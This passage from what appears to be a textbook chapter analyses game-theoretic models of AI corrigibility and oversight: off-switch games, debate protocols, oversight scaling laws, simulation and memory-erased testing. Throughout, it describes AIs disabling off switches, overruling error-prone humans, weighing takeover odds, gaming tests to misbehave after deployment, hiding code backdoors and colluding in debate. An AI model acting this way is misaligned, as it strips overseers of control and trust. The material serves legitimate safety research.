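Human error matters even when the human and the AI want the same outcome, because an AI that expects a person to decide badly may have reason not to let that person decide. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the standard model of this problem.

### The off-switch game

The game has one human and one AI. The AI is considering an action and wants to maximise the human's payoff. The human knows what the action is worth to her, but the AI doesn't. The AI moves first and has three choices. It can act at once without her approval, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for her to either allow it or switch the AI off.

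Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. If she never makes mistakes, the AI's choices compare as follows:

| The AI's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 7 |

The AI does best to defer to the human and let her switch it off, because she does so only when the AI's action would have left her 10 worse off.

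Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the AI thinks the action could be good or bad, even if it is nearly certain the action is good. But the advantage can be very small. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) considers an AI assistant that might book an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. If the hotel's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

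The result also requires her decision to depend on what the action is worth. If she pressed the switch at random, her choice would carry no information about that worth. Waiting would then amount to picking randomly between acting and shutting down, which can't be better on average than choosing the better of the two.

### When the human can be wrong

Now suppose she judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e, so deferring is worth

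0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.3 × e × 10 = 7 − 10e.

Acting is still worth 4, so the AI defers only if e is at most 0.3. An AI that acted at once would be wrong 30% of the time, so it defers only if she would be wrong no more often than that. The threshold falls as the AI becomes more confident:

| AI's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Highest human error rate at which it defers |
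|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 40% |
| 70% | 4 | 30% |
| 90% | 8 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 1% |

An AI has less reason to defer to a human when it is better informed and she is more prone to error, even if it wants exactly what she wants. If it also reasons far better than she does, it is more often confident and she is more often wrong, which further weakens its reason to defer.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derived a general formula for an AI whose estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The advantage of deferring over the AI's best alternative is

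Δ = σ²s − |μ|c.

Here s is the average rate at which her chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules what the AI would have done by itself. The first term is what the AI gains from the information in her decisions, and it shrinks as the AI's uncertainty σ² shrinks. The second term is what the AI would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

The human may be better off with an AI that doesn't defer to her. If she errs 25% of the time, the AI in the example would defer, and her average payoff would be 4.5. If the AI could first run a test that is right 90% of the time, it would act after a good result and switch itself off after a bad one, without ever consulting her. Her average payoff would then rise to 6.

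*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) found the same trade-off in a repeated game where the human gives orders and the AI learns her preferences from them. The best possible AI obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. Otherwise it obeys less as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for her. The more often she errs, the more she eventually gains from its disobedience, although it learns more slowly because her orders are less informative.

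All of this depends on the AI being right about its own reliability. Suppose it is 95% confident when it should be 70% confident, and the human errs 10% of the time. The AI expects 9 from acting and 8.5 from deferring, so it acts, but acting is really worth 4 and deferring is worth 6. The human would find it hard to tell this AI from one that did know better, because both would overrule her with the same confidence.

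Milli and colleagues also found that an AI becomes too disobedient if its model leaves out something the human cares about. Adding irrelevant considerations to the model makes the AI more obedient. They conclude that designers should err on the side of obedience while such models remain unreliable.

People can also try to make fewer mistakes, for example by deciding by majority vote. If a single overseer errs 35% of the time, the AI in the example acts without asking. If three such overseers vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority errs only 28% of the time, and the AI would defer to it. But an AI that was 95% confident would defer only if the group had nearly 30 overseers.

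### Which mistakes matter

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled human error as quantal response, in which people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Their own example of a fallible human is a toddler riding to preschool in a self-driving car, and they say that showing the toddler a big red off switch would be irresponsible. This example doesn't fit the model well, because a toddler isn't any more reliable in an emergency.

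Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, allow any pattern of mistakes. They show that the AI's choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the human's chance of judging correctly in each case. (Their main theorem misprints one of the probabilities, but the proof has it right.)

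It follows that, compared with acting at once, deferring is worth exactly as much as the human's vetoes. The AI gains when she blocks a bad action and loses when she blocks a good one. If she blocks bad actions with probability v and good ones with probability w, then in the example deferring is at least as good as acting when

3v ≥ 7w.

A human who approves everything gives the AI no reason to bypass her, although consulting her is pointless. A human who blocks every bad action and half the good ones does give it a reason, because deferring to her is worth 3 and bypassing her is worth 3.5. So in this model an AI has more reason to disable the off switch under a nervous overseer than under a lax one. If fear of AI made people press the switch more readily, an AI that wanted to help them would have more reason to disable it.

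Asking can also lower the payoff, for instance through delay. In the example, a reduction of 1 lowers the highest acceptable error rate from 30% to 20%. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, analyse a version in which the human first sends the AI examples of her preferences. They prove that an AI that is certain of what she wants never defers to a fallible human, and that if asking lowers the payoff, it won't defer even to a perfect one. An AI that is uncertain may still not defer to a fallible human.

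Neth points out that even if Alice never makes a mistake, the AI may mishear her. In the second hotel example, asking was better than booking by only half a unit. If the AI mistook a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time, it would do better to book without asking. In the first example, where the AI was less sure that she would like the hotel, asking would remain the better choice up to an error rate of about 31%.

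### An AI with limits of its own

The argument for deference treats the human's decision as free information, which an ideal player never refuses. Neth notes that the underlying theorem assumes an AI that is certain to revise its beliefs correctly. Exact revision is too hard to compute in many realistic problems, so an AI that understood its own limits would expect to make some mistakes. Such an AI could rationally refuse free information in some situations, including a human's opinion. An AI designed to pay special attention to the worst case might also refuse, because information can mislead.

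In practice, whether an AI tracks its uncertainty at all may matter more than how accurately it does so. Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations in which an AI learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. An AI that kept only its single best estimate, which they liken to an ordinary neural network, never deferred. The AI sometimes deferred under each of three methods that tracked uncertainty with varying accuracy, and the differences between these methods were fairly small.

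Developers might therefore want to make an AI more uncertain than the evidence justifies. If the AI in the example put the chance of success at 50%, it would defer to anyone who was right more than half the time. If the human erred 40% of the time, deferring to her would lower her payoff only from 4 to 3. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows with the number of actions available. The AI also has to choose which action to propose, and if it hardly knows what she wants, it will often propose the wrong one.

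### Several AI agents

*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) studies *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to accept correction, in settings with more than one agent. In one of the paper's games, an AI defends a computer network against an attacker. The AI can make one of two moves or ask a human, who has seen the attacker's move.

If the human is perfectly rational and on the defender's side, the defender asks whenever it is at all uncertain which of its moves is better. If the human decides by tossing a coin, asking is never strictly better than choosing alone. This holds in the worked example, where deferring to a coin-tosser is worth 2, halfway between the values of acting and shutting down. When Dable-Heath and colleagues gave the defender three moves instead of two, it was less willing to ask an unreliable human.

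They also studied two AI agents that can each ask the human. When the agents are unsure whether their interests conflict, there is a range in which an agent asks *more* often as the human becomes less rational. One possible reason is that the agents randomise in this range. As in the software licence game, a change in one player's payoffs may then change the other player's behaviour instead, so a more reliable human might lead the agents to ask less often. The simple relationship between human error and deference may therefore not hold when several AIs react to each other.

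### When each side knows something the other doesn't

The human in the original game knows exactly what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their main example, an AI has some code that would delete files for a human. She knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the AI knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and both sides receive the same payoff if the code runs:

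| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| **She has the old version** | +3 | −5 |
| **She has the new version** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the human can't tell which code it has. Her best policy is then to approve only if she has the new version, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They can do better if the AI runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. She then knows that any request is about new-version code, and can block it if she has the old version. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. So the AI acts without asking her half the time, although both are perfectly rational and want the same thing.

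Garber and colleagues proved that an AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the AI knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the human sees either only the first digit of the version number or the whole number. With the whole number, she can block only the most harmful combination, so the pair does best if the AI asks about one kind of code instead of both.

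These plans require her to work out what a request implies. Garber and colleagues also consider a human who decides as if the AI's request carried no information. Giving this human more information can lower the payoff, so even an AI trying to help her might do better by keeping her less informed.

#### A region of avoidable harm

Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, shows how damaging this kind of mistake can be. The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which an AI decides whether to go ahead or ask, and a human decides whether to trust it or oversee it. In Tong's version, the human knows what she values and the AI knows how good its proposed action is.

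In Tong's example, a warehouse robot proposes to take an item quickly from a high shelf. Its sensors show that the shelf is about to give way. The human operator can't see this and puts the chance of a hazard at 30%. For her, the action is worth 430 if the shelf is safe and −840 if it isn't, so she expects

0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49

and would let the robot go ahead. Asking costs 100. If she ignores what a request implies, she will approve anyway, so the robot would waste 100 by asking. It goes ahead, and most likely the stack falls into the aisle.

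If she understood that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, she would stop it at once. The robot isn't sure that she minds the damage, because some operators in the model would accept the action even on an unsafe shelf. When she understands why the robot asks, asking is worthwhile if the chance that she minds is above 100/840, or about 12%. At 50%, the arrangement raises the average payoff by 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per job.

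Without that understanding, she would step in only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/1,270, or about 34%. Avoidable harm can therefore occur when the chance that she minds is above 12% and she puts the chance of a hazard at 34% or less. Then the robot knows about the hazard and she would want to stop it, but the robot doesn't ask.

Part of the harm arises because the model only lets the robot go ahead or ask, whereas in the original off-switch game it could also have switched itself off. Still, people could correct the mistake in this example quite easily. The operator's estimate of the danger may be reasonable, and she only has to learn what a request means. Learning this would not help if the robot asked about everything, because a request would then give her no information.

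She may also learn over time. If the shelf is unsafe, each attempt has a 90% chance of ending in a toppled stack or a dropped item, which would reveal the hazard. The robot can also ask once, even though it expects her to ignore the request, so that she takes the next one seriously. If the next job counts for 90% as much as this one, asking once is better than never asking when the chance that she minds is above about 13%. In both cases she can learn from the robot because it shares her payoff. If it had other goals, she would need some way to check its claims.

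### An AI that doesn't share the human's aims

The most important objection to these models is that they assume the AI cares about the human's payoff. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that getting an AI to do so is a difficult open problem.

Suppose a misaligned AI gets 10 from the action whatever it is worth to the human. She approves 70% of proposals if she makes no mistakes, so deferring is worth 7 to the AI and acting is worth 10. Making the AI less certain of what she wants doesn't give it a reason to defer, because it doesn't care what she wants.

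The AI might still defer because disabling the switch is risky. If the attempt succeeds with probability w and otherwise ends in shutdown, the AI defers when w is below 0.7. Its choice therefore depends on how well people have protected the switch, as in Saklakov's model of confrontation when an attempted takeover can fail. The human's mistakes affect this choice only by changing how often she approves. If she errs 30% of the time, she approves 58% of proposals, so an attempt with a slightly lower chance of success becomes worthwhile.

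Even an AI that cares about the human's payoff may stop deferring to her if it can learn her preferences another way. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might disable its off switch, study what she wants, and then decide for itself whether to act. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats the lack of such alternatives as a third condition for deference, after the conditions that the AI's uncertainty is well calibrated and that the human is reasonably rational.

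### Deference as a goal or a rule

Deference can come from an AI's values rather than from uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi builds deference into what the AI values, partly by rewarding the AI for keeping the off switch working. The approach ranks the AI's goals so that no gain on its task can make up for a loss on a higher-ranked goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* describes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing the modified goal will accept changes to it.

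In the worked example, if the human decided by tossing a coin, an AI that always deferred would leave her with 2 instead of 4. In general, always deferring lowers her payoff by 10e − 3 whenever e is above 0.3. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) notes that technical solutions sometimes carry a high "safety tax", meaning a loss of usefulness.

In return, the rule protects her against an overconfident AI. Suppose the AI thinks the action has a 70% chance of being good when the real figure is 40%. Acting then loses 2 on average, while deferring to a human who decides by tossing a coin loses only 1. When an AI reasons far better than its overseers, they can't easily judge whether its confidence is justified, so the rule seems valuable. But the AI will also carry out their mistaken decisions, so it is important to reduce those mistakes too.

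These proposals describe what an AI should value, but developers would still have to train it to hold those values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has argued that corrigibility may be fairly stable under training. According to *The Veto Variable*, the idea is that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could push an AI back towards corrigibility when it falls slightly short. Joe Carlsmith has examined whether training by default instead produces an AI that schemes to protect its own goals, and left the question open. *The Veto Variable* concludes that no existing result settles it.

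## How a weaker reasoner can check or predict a stronger one

People who can't be sure that training has given an AI the right values can still try to check its claims or predict its actions. This may work even when the AI reasons far better than they do, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. For example, someone who can't solve a very hard sudoku can check a finished grid in a minute.

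### Questioning an untrusted prover

Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied *interactive proofs*, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover it doesn't trust. An honest prover can convince the verifier of a true claim, but any prover has only a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

Suppose a colour-blind woman has two balls that look identical to her, and a man claims that one is red and the other green. She holds one in each hand and lets him look. Then she puts her hands behind her back, secretly tosses a coin, swaps the balls if it lands heads, shows them again and asks whether she swapped them. He is right every time if the colours differ, but can only guess if the balls are identical. By guessing, he passes one round with probability ½ and 20 rounds with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million.

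She ends up almost certain of something she can't see for herself. The man's intelligence makes no difference as long as he can't learn how the coin landed, just as no intruder could outwit the guard who tossed a coin in secret.

In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that a verifier with a modest computer and a coin to flip can use an interactive proof to check an all-powerful prover's answer to any problem in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve using memory that grows only moderately with the size of the problem, however long it takes. One is working out who wins a large game of Hex if both sides play perfectly.

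*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains why this result doesn't carry over directly to the oversight of AI. Shamir's method needs an exact mathematical description of the computation. Nobody can write one if the answer depends on human judgment, such as whether the clauses of a contract are fair. The verifier can only ask a person about one clause at a time. Other researchers have proved that no single-prover method works for every computation of this kind. If one wrong judgment in a thousand could reverse the conclusion, the verifier may have to check all thousand.

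Chen and colleagues designed protocols for conclusions that survive a small share of errors. Suppose a conclusion would change only if more than 5% of the judgments behind it were wrong. A prover defending a false conclusion must misreport more than 5% of those judgments, and 60 random checks would catch at least one of these errors more than 95% of the time. The full protocol also makes the prover commit at the start, so it can't adapt its answers to the verifier's questions.

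### Two AIs and a judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two AIs argue for opposite answers and a human decides who won. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one. They proved that a judge with limited computing power can settle any problem in PSPACE this way, even one that relies on human judgment.

*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple form of debate called cross-examination. Suppose Alice claims to know the result of a calculation with a million elementary steps, and writes down the result of each one. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs, and the judge checks only that step. If Alice lied about the final result, there must be at least one wrong step that Bob can point to. If she was honest, any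 accusation he makes will fail.

The judge reads about 20 binary digits to learn which step Bob means, and three more for Alice's result and its two inputs. A calculation a thousand times as long would add only about ten digits. The paper proves that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the number of digits the judge needs to read grows only logarithmically.

But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no AI has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) has a more realistic goal, which is that an honest debater should need little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, and the number of human judgments should stay the same however long the computation is. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form people could judge. In a debate about a large program, they would have to explain every part, even though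 it would be much quicker to examine only the disputed one.

#### Flaws that neither side can find

Zooming in causes a different problem, which Beth Barnes described in 2020. Suppose Alice claims that a very large number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. She splits the range of possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob must choose an interval to dispute, and Alice then splits that one into ten.

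Both debaters can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so they know Alice's argument contains a flaw. But neither has a fast way to find the factors, so Bob can't tell which interval to choose. If only one interval is wrong each time, his chance of guessing correctly ten times in a row is one in ten billion. The difficulty of factoring a product of large primes protects a dishonest debater here, whereas in the factoring game it protected a weak player from a stronger one.

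In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Bob can express doubt without locating the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice makes ten smaller claims, one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 when the claim is true and loses 0.9 when it is false. Her average gain is

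0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Bob doesn't have to find the flaw, because Alice can't profit from an argument whose flaw neither of them can find.

An honest Alice has a harder time. If her ten claims must all be true for the conclusion to hold, Bob can reject the conclusion while giving each claim only a 10% chance of being wrong. She would gain very little by showing that any one of these doubts was mistaken. The protocol therefore favours *stable* arguments. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. A lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten claims to be true has ρ = 10.

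If no stable argument for a true answer exists, an honest Alice may lose. False answers still lose on average, even when the argument for them is unstable, so the protocol errs on the side of caution. (The authors corrected the definition of stability in July 2026, after finding an error in their main theorem.)

The proof also requires Bob to put in more effort than Alice. The bound on his effort contains the factor q × 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of claims into which she splits each argument. The factor is about 1,500 for three claims and about 11 billion for ten, so their efforts are comparable only if she splits each argument into very few claims.

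#### Objecting that an argument is fragile

A newer protocol gives Bob an easier job. In an example from *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a claim counts as true if most of the published papers on it are correct and support it. Alice says that two-thirds of the papers qualify. If the claim is false, at most half qualify, so she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob picks at random from those she says qualify, so his chance of picking a misdescribed one is at least (1/6)/(2/3) = 1/4. Repeating this a few times would probably expose her.

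If Alice says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single misdescribed paper could reverse the result, so Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol instead lets him object that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case Alice loses.

The same method works when the smaller claims need arguments of their own. Suppose the argument has five levels, and Bob has a one-in-four chance of choosing a false claim at each. One debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/4⁵, or 1/1,024, and 3,000 debates expose it about 95% of the time. With 99 claims at each level, checking everything would take about 9.5 billion human judgments.

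Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together and choose at random with the right probabilities. He doesn't have to work out which of her claims are false, which seems especially valuable if Alice reasons far better than anyone people could trust to play Bob. Honesty is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, so neither has to predict what the other will do. In the prover–estimator protocol, by contrast, Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's.

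Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better if it uses human judgment only by asking people questions. It therefore still takes a lot of work to use debate to check arguments that depend on every step, such as long mathematical proofs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical proofs and using debate for questions where the evidence is less precise.

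#### When the judge is wrong

A debate still depends on the human's verdict, so an AI that can out-persuade debate champions might win while arguing for a wrong answer. Narrowing the dispute to one simple question probably reduces this risk without removing it.

A judge's wrong verdicts can also lead an AI to make a larger number of mistakes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies AIs that have to learn the right answers from the verdicts on their debates. For any number d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes if every verdict is right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 20, a judge who was wrong 1% of the time might produce an AI that was wrong far more often. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the error rate eventually falls to about the share of labels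 that are wrong.

Lechner and colleagues also found problems that opposing debaters never learn to solve, but that debaters with a shared aim of finding the truth solve after a limited number of mistakes. Relying on debaters to cooperate would be risky, because their rivalry protects the judge. Two misaligned AIs that cooperated could agree on a lie.

### Oversight between unequal players

The theorems describe what the best possible players can achieve. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well language models performed when one had to oversee another. They call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini.

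Every model played both roles against many others and received a separate rating for each. The ratings work as they do in chess. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard wins with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent therefore wins one time in eleven. The researchers compared these ratings with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise, then level off once it played perfectly. They found this pattern in a simple counting game with a known winning strategy.

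They then tried four games that resemble oversight more closely. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy who eliminates one of them each night. In Debate, a judge decides between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a harmful function in a program and another reviews the code. In Wargames, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a fictional company, another plays its monitor, and a third narrates and decides the outcome.

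From the results, the researchers estimated how often oversight would succeed if the Houdini's general rating were 400 points above that of the most capable trusted model:

| Game | Role that gained more from general skill | Estimated success of oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Guard | 13.5% |
| Debate | Guard | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Guard | 9.4% |

At this gap, the estimate for debate is barely above the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, even though debate looks by far the safest of the four games. All four estimates fall further as the gap grows.

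In Backdoor Code, more capable models were more likely to write a hidden function that worked, but the functions that worked weren't any harder to detect. The stronger models' advantage therefore came more from programming skill than from deception.

#### Overseeing in small steps

These estimates already allow for a chain of overseers, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a still stronger one, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed.

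Suppose the final AI is 800 points above the first overseer in general skill, and that general skill helps both roles equally. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard, who has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of the same general skill. The formula then gives:

| Steps in the chain | Chance that each step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
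| 4 | 76% | 33% |
| 8 | 85% | 27% |

Four steps are best here, and adding more makes failure somewhere in the chain more likely. If the Guard had no advantage at equal skill, one step would succeed 1% of the time and two steps 0.8%. Chains help when the rules favour the overseer, so designing better games may help more than adding overseers.

Even the best chain in this example fails two times in three. The risk of failure also grows if people need a new round of oversight for each generation of AI. If each round has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through seven rounds without a failure is about 48%.

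The exact figures are not reliable forecasts for present systems. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, are now old, and they were told to play a part. A model may be much better or worse at really escaping than at pretending to escape in a story. The calculation also treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model becomes trustworthy once the Guard has won, which the games don't test.

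### Reading the AI's strategy

All these overseers have to judge an opponent whose inner workings they can't inspect. Ismail (2022), in *Political economy of superhuman AI*, instead considers a person who can read the AI's program and knows its strategy in every game. Ismail proves that, under two further assumptions about the person, no AI can be superhuman.

Here, an AI is "superhuman" relative to a person if it outperforms them in at least one game, is not outperformed by them in any game, and never, in the opinion of experts, plays worse than an average human. One player outperforms another if it gets a higher expected payoff over a contest in which the two swap roles.

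Ismail's three assumptions are:

- *Access*: the person can read and copy the AI's program, but not change it.
- *Rationality*: the person always chooses a best response to the AI's strategy.
- *Freedom of the mind*: the AI can't copy the person's brain in a way that would let it predict their decisions.

The proof uses a long centipede game, but the four-move version with Rita and Bruce shows the idea. Suppose the AI plays Rita, and its program would take the money on turn 3. A person who has read the program takes the money on turn 2, and gets $0.80 while the AI gets $0.20. The players then swap roles, and the AI's program for Bruce would take the money on turn 4. The person takes it on turn 3, and gets $1.60 while the AI gets $0.40. Over both games, the person gets $2.40 and the AI gets $0.60.

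The AI could avoid losing by always taking the money at its first opportunity. The person would do the same, and each would finish with $0.50. But people playing each other usually earn far more than that, so experts would rate the AI's play as below average. To satisfy the experts, the AI has to pass fairly often, and the person can exploit that.

#### What happens without each assumption

Without access, the person has to act on a guess about what the AI will do. Someone playing Bruce might wait for turn 4 because they expect the AI to keep passing. If the AI takes the money on turn 3 instead, it gets $1.60 and the person gets $0.40.

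If the person isn't rational, they can know the AI's strategy and still choose a bad reply. Rationality seems the most doubtful assumption when the AI reasons far better than people do. Anyone can download Stockfish and read its code, but that doesn't enable them to beat it. They could probably match it by letting a copy choose their moves, but finding a strategy that beats it is much harder.

Access to a machine's program can still save a weaker reasoner a lot of time. At one move per second, finding the combination-lock machine's 30-move sequence by trial and error could take decades, but someone who had read the sequence in the program could enter it in half a minute.

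If the assumption of freedom of the mind fails, the AI might predict the person's reply and change its own strategy in response. Ismail argues that two players can't, in general, both be rational and predict each other correctly, so the outcome may depend on which has more computing power. He recommends strict rules on digital copies of human brains, but an AI might not need such a copy to predict people. Leela learned to exploit people's chess habits from records of their games, and good statistical predictions could weaken the assumption in other contests too.

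Even when all three assumptions hold, the conclusion is modest, because an AI that lost to people only at the centipede game would not be superhuman by this definition but could still beat them at every important contest. Ismail also recommends making AI research widely accessible, but the theorem only requires that the person playing against the AI can read its program.

### Running a copy

Reading a modern AI's program is of limited use, because it consists mostly of billions of numbers whose effects are hard to work out. People can instead run a copy and watch what it does, which takes computing power but little insight. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023) examines games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other, and when this creates an equilibrium that is better for both.

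Suppose a human can keep a task or give it to an AI. Each gets 0 if the human keeps it and 2 if the AI does it honestly. If the AI abuses the human's trust, it gets 3 and the human loses 4. A rational AI would abuse that trust, so the human keeps the task and both get 0.

Now suppose the human can give up 0.2 in payoff to run a simulation that shows what the AI will do. In one equilibrium, the human simulates the AI a third of the time and otherwise trusts it without checking. The AI always gets 2 if it is honest. If it plans to abuse the human's trust, it gets 3 when the human doesn't simulate and nothing when the human does, which also averages 2. The AI is therefore willing to randomise, and it plans abuse 5% of the time. The human averages 1.7, so both do much better than before.

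Halving the payoff the human loses by simulating would halve the rate of abuse, but the human would still have to simulate a third of the time. It also remains an equilibrium for the human to keep the task, so being able to simulate makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it.

This only works if the copy does what the original would do. An AI that could recognise a simulation would be honest there and abuse the human's trust afterwards.

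### Tests the AI can't recognise

*Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) shows how people could use an AI's uncertainty about whether its situation is real. In the paper, a human must decide whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned. The human can first run any number of tests that look exactly like the real task, erasing the AI's memory after each. The AI knows how the procedure works but not whether it is in a test.

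A misaligned AI gains R by misbehaving in the real task and loses 1 by behaving well there. It gets 0 if the human never deploys it, and its behaviour in tests doesn't directly affect its payoff. If it could recognise tests, it would behave well in all of them and misbehave once deployed, so the human would learn nothing from them.

Because it can't tell them apart, it has to behave well with the same probability p every time. Suppose the human runs N tests and deploys the AI only if it behaves well in all of them. The AI's expected payoff is

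pᴺ × [R(1 − p) − p].

The first factor is its chance of passing, and the second is what it expects from deployment. Behaving well more often raises its chance of passing but makes deployment less valuable. The best compromise is

p = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1).

With R = 9 and ten tests, a misaligned AI behaves well in each test 82% of the time and passes all ten only 13% of the time, while an aligned AI always passes. Chen and colleagues call this *screening*, and it becomes almost perfect as the number of tests grows.

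Screening takes longer when a misaligned AI has more to gain. With R = 999, such an AI would pass a thousand tests about 14% of the time. An AI hoping to take over the world might value its one real opportunity even more highly.

#### Making a misaligned AI behave

Tests can also *discipline* a misaligned AI by giving it a reason to behave well after deployment. Suppose the human gains 1 if the AI behaves well in the real task and loses 1 if it behaves badly. The human would then benefit from deploying any AI that behaved well more than half the time. With R = 9, a misaligned AI would accept deployment as long as it had to behave well no more than 90% of the time.

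The human can therefore announce a pass mark of slightly less than 90% good behavior over a large number of tests. A misaligned AI does best to behave well just often enough to pass. After deployment it still can't tell that the task is real, so it again behaves well about 90% of the time. The human's average payoff from deploying it is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, compared with 0 from screening it out.

This depends on the human being able to commit to not deploying an AI that fails the tests. If an AI failed but would behave well almost 90% of the time, the human would be tempted to deploy it anyway, and an AI that foresaw this would have no reason to behave well. Without commitment, the human can do no better than screen out every misaligned AI.

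Discipline is also a poor safeguard against catastrophe. If one bad action did a million times as much harm as a good action did good, the human would need the AI to behave well more than 99.9999% of the time. Screening would be the better aim unless the AI valued deployment enough to behave well that often.

#### Partial clues

A capable AI might find clues about whether a task is real or a test. Chen and colleagues proved that screening still becomes almost perfect with enough tests, if every clue the AI might see has at least some minimum probability of appearing in a test. An AI that misbehaves only when a task looks real would then misbehave in some tests, because some tests look real.

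But the number of tests needed can rise steeply. Suppose a task "looks real" 90% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is a test. With R = 9, the AI's best strategy is always to behave well when a task looks like a test, and to misbehave at least some of the time when it looks real. Its chance of passing every test is then much higher:

| Number of tests | No clues | Clues that are right 90% of the time |
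|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 90% |
| 10 | 13% | 35% |
| 50 | 0.2% | 21% |
| 200 | Less than one in a billion | 4% |

If every real task contained a detail that no test did, the AI could behave well until it saw that detail, and running more tests would not help. An AI that reasons better is more likely to notice such details, so people gain more from making the tests realistic than from trying to outthink the AI.

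#### If the AI remembers

People could let the AI keep its memory and make the number of tests unpredictable. Suppose they choose a number from 0 to 99 at random, run that many tests, and deploy the AI if it passes all of them. A misaligned AI does best to misbehave at the first opportunity, and 99 times out of 100 that opportunity is a test.

The weakness is that the human has to deploy an untested AI whenever the number is 0, although a misaligned one would certainly misbehave. A suspicious human would want to break the rule and test the AI first. If the AI expects that, it behaves well until it is deployed. Chen and colleagues proved that if the human can't commit to a rule, testing an AI that remembers the tests is no better than deciding from initial suspicion alone. Erasing the AI's memory removes the need for commitment, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that doing so repeatedly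 might be wrong if AI systems have welfare.

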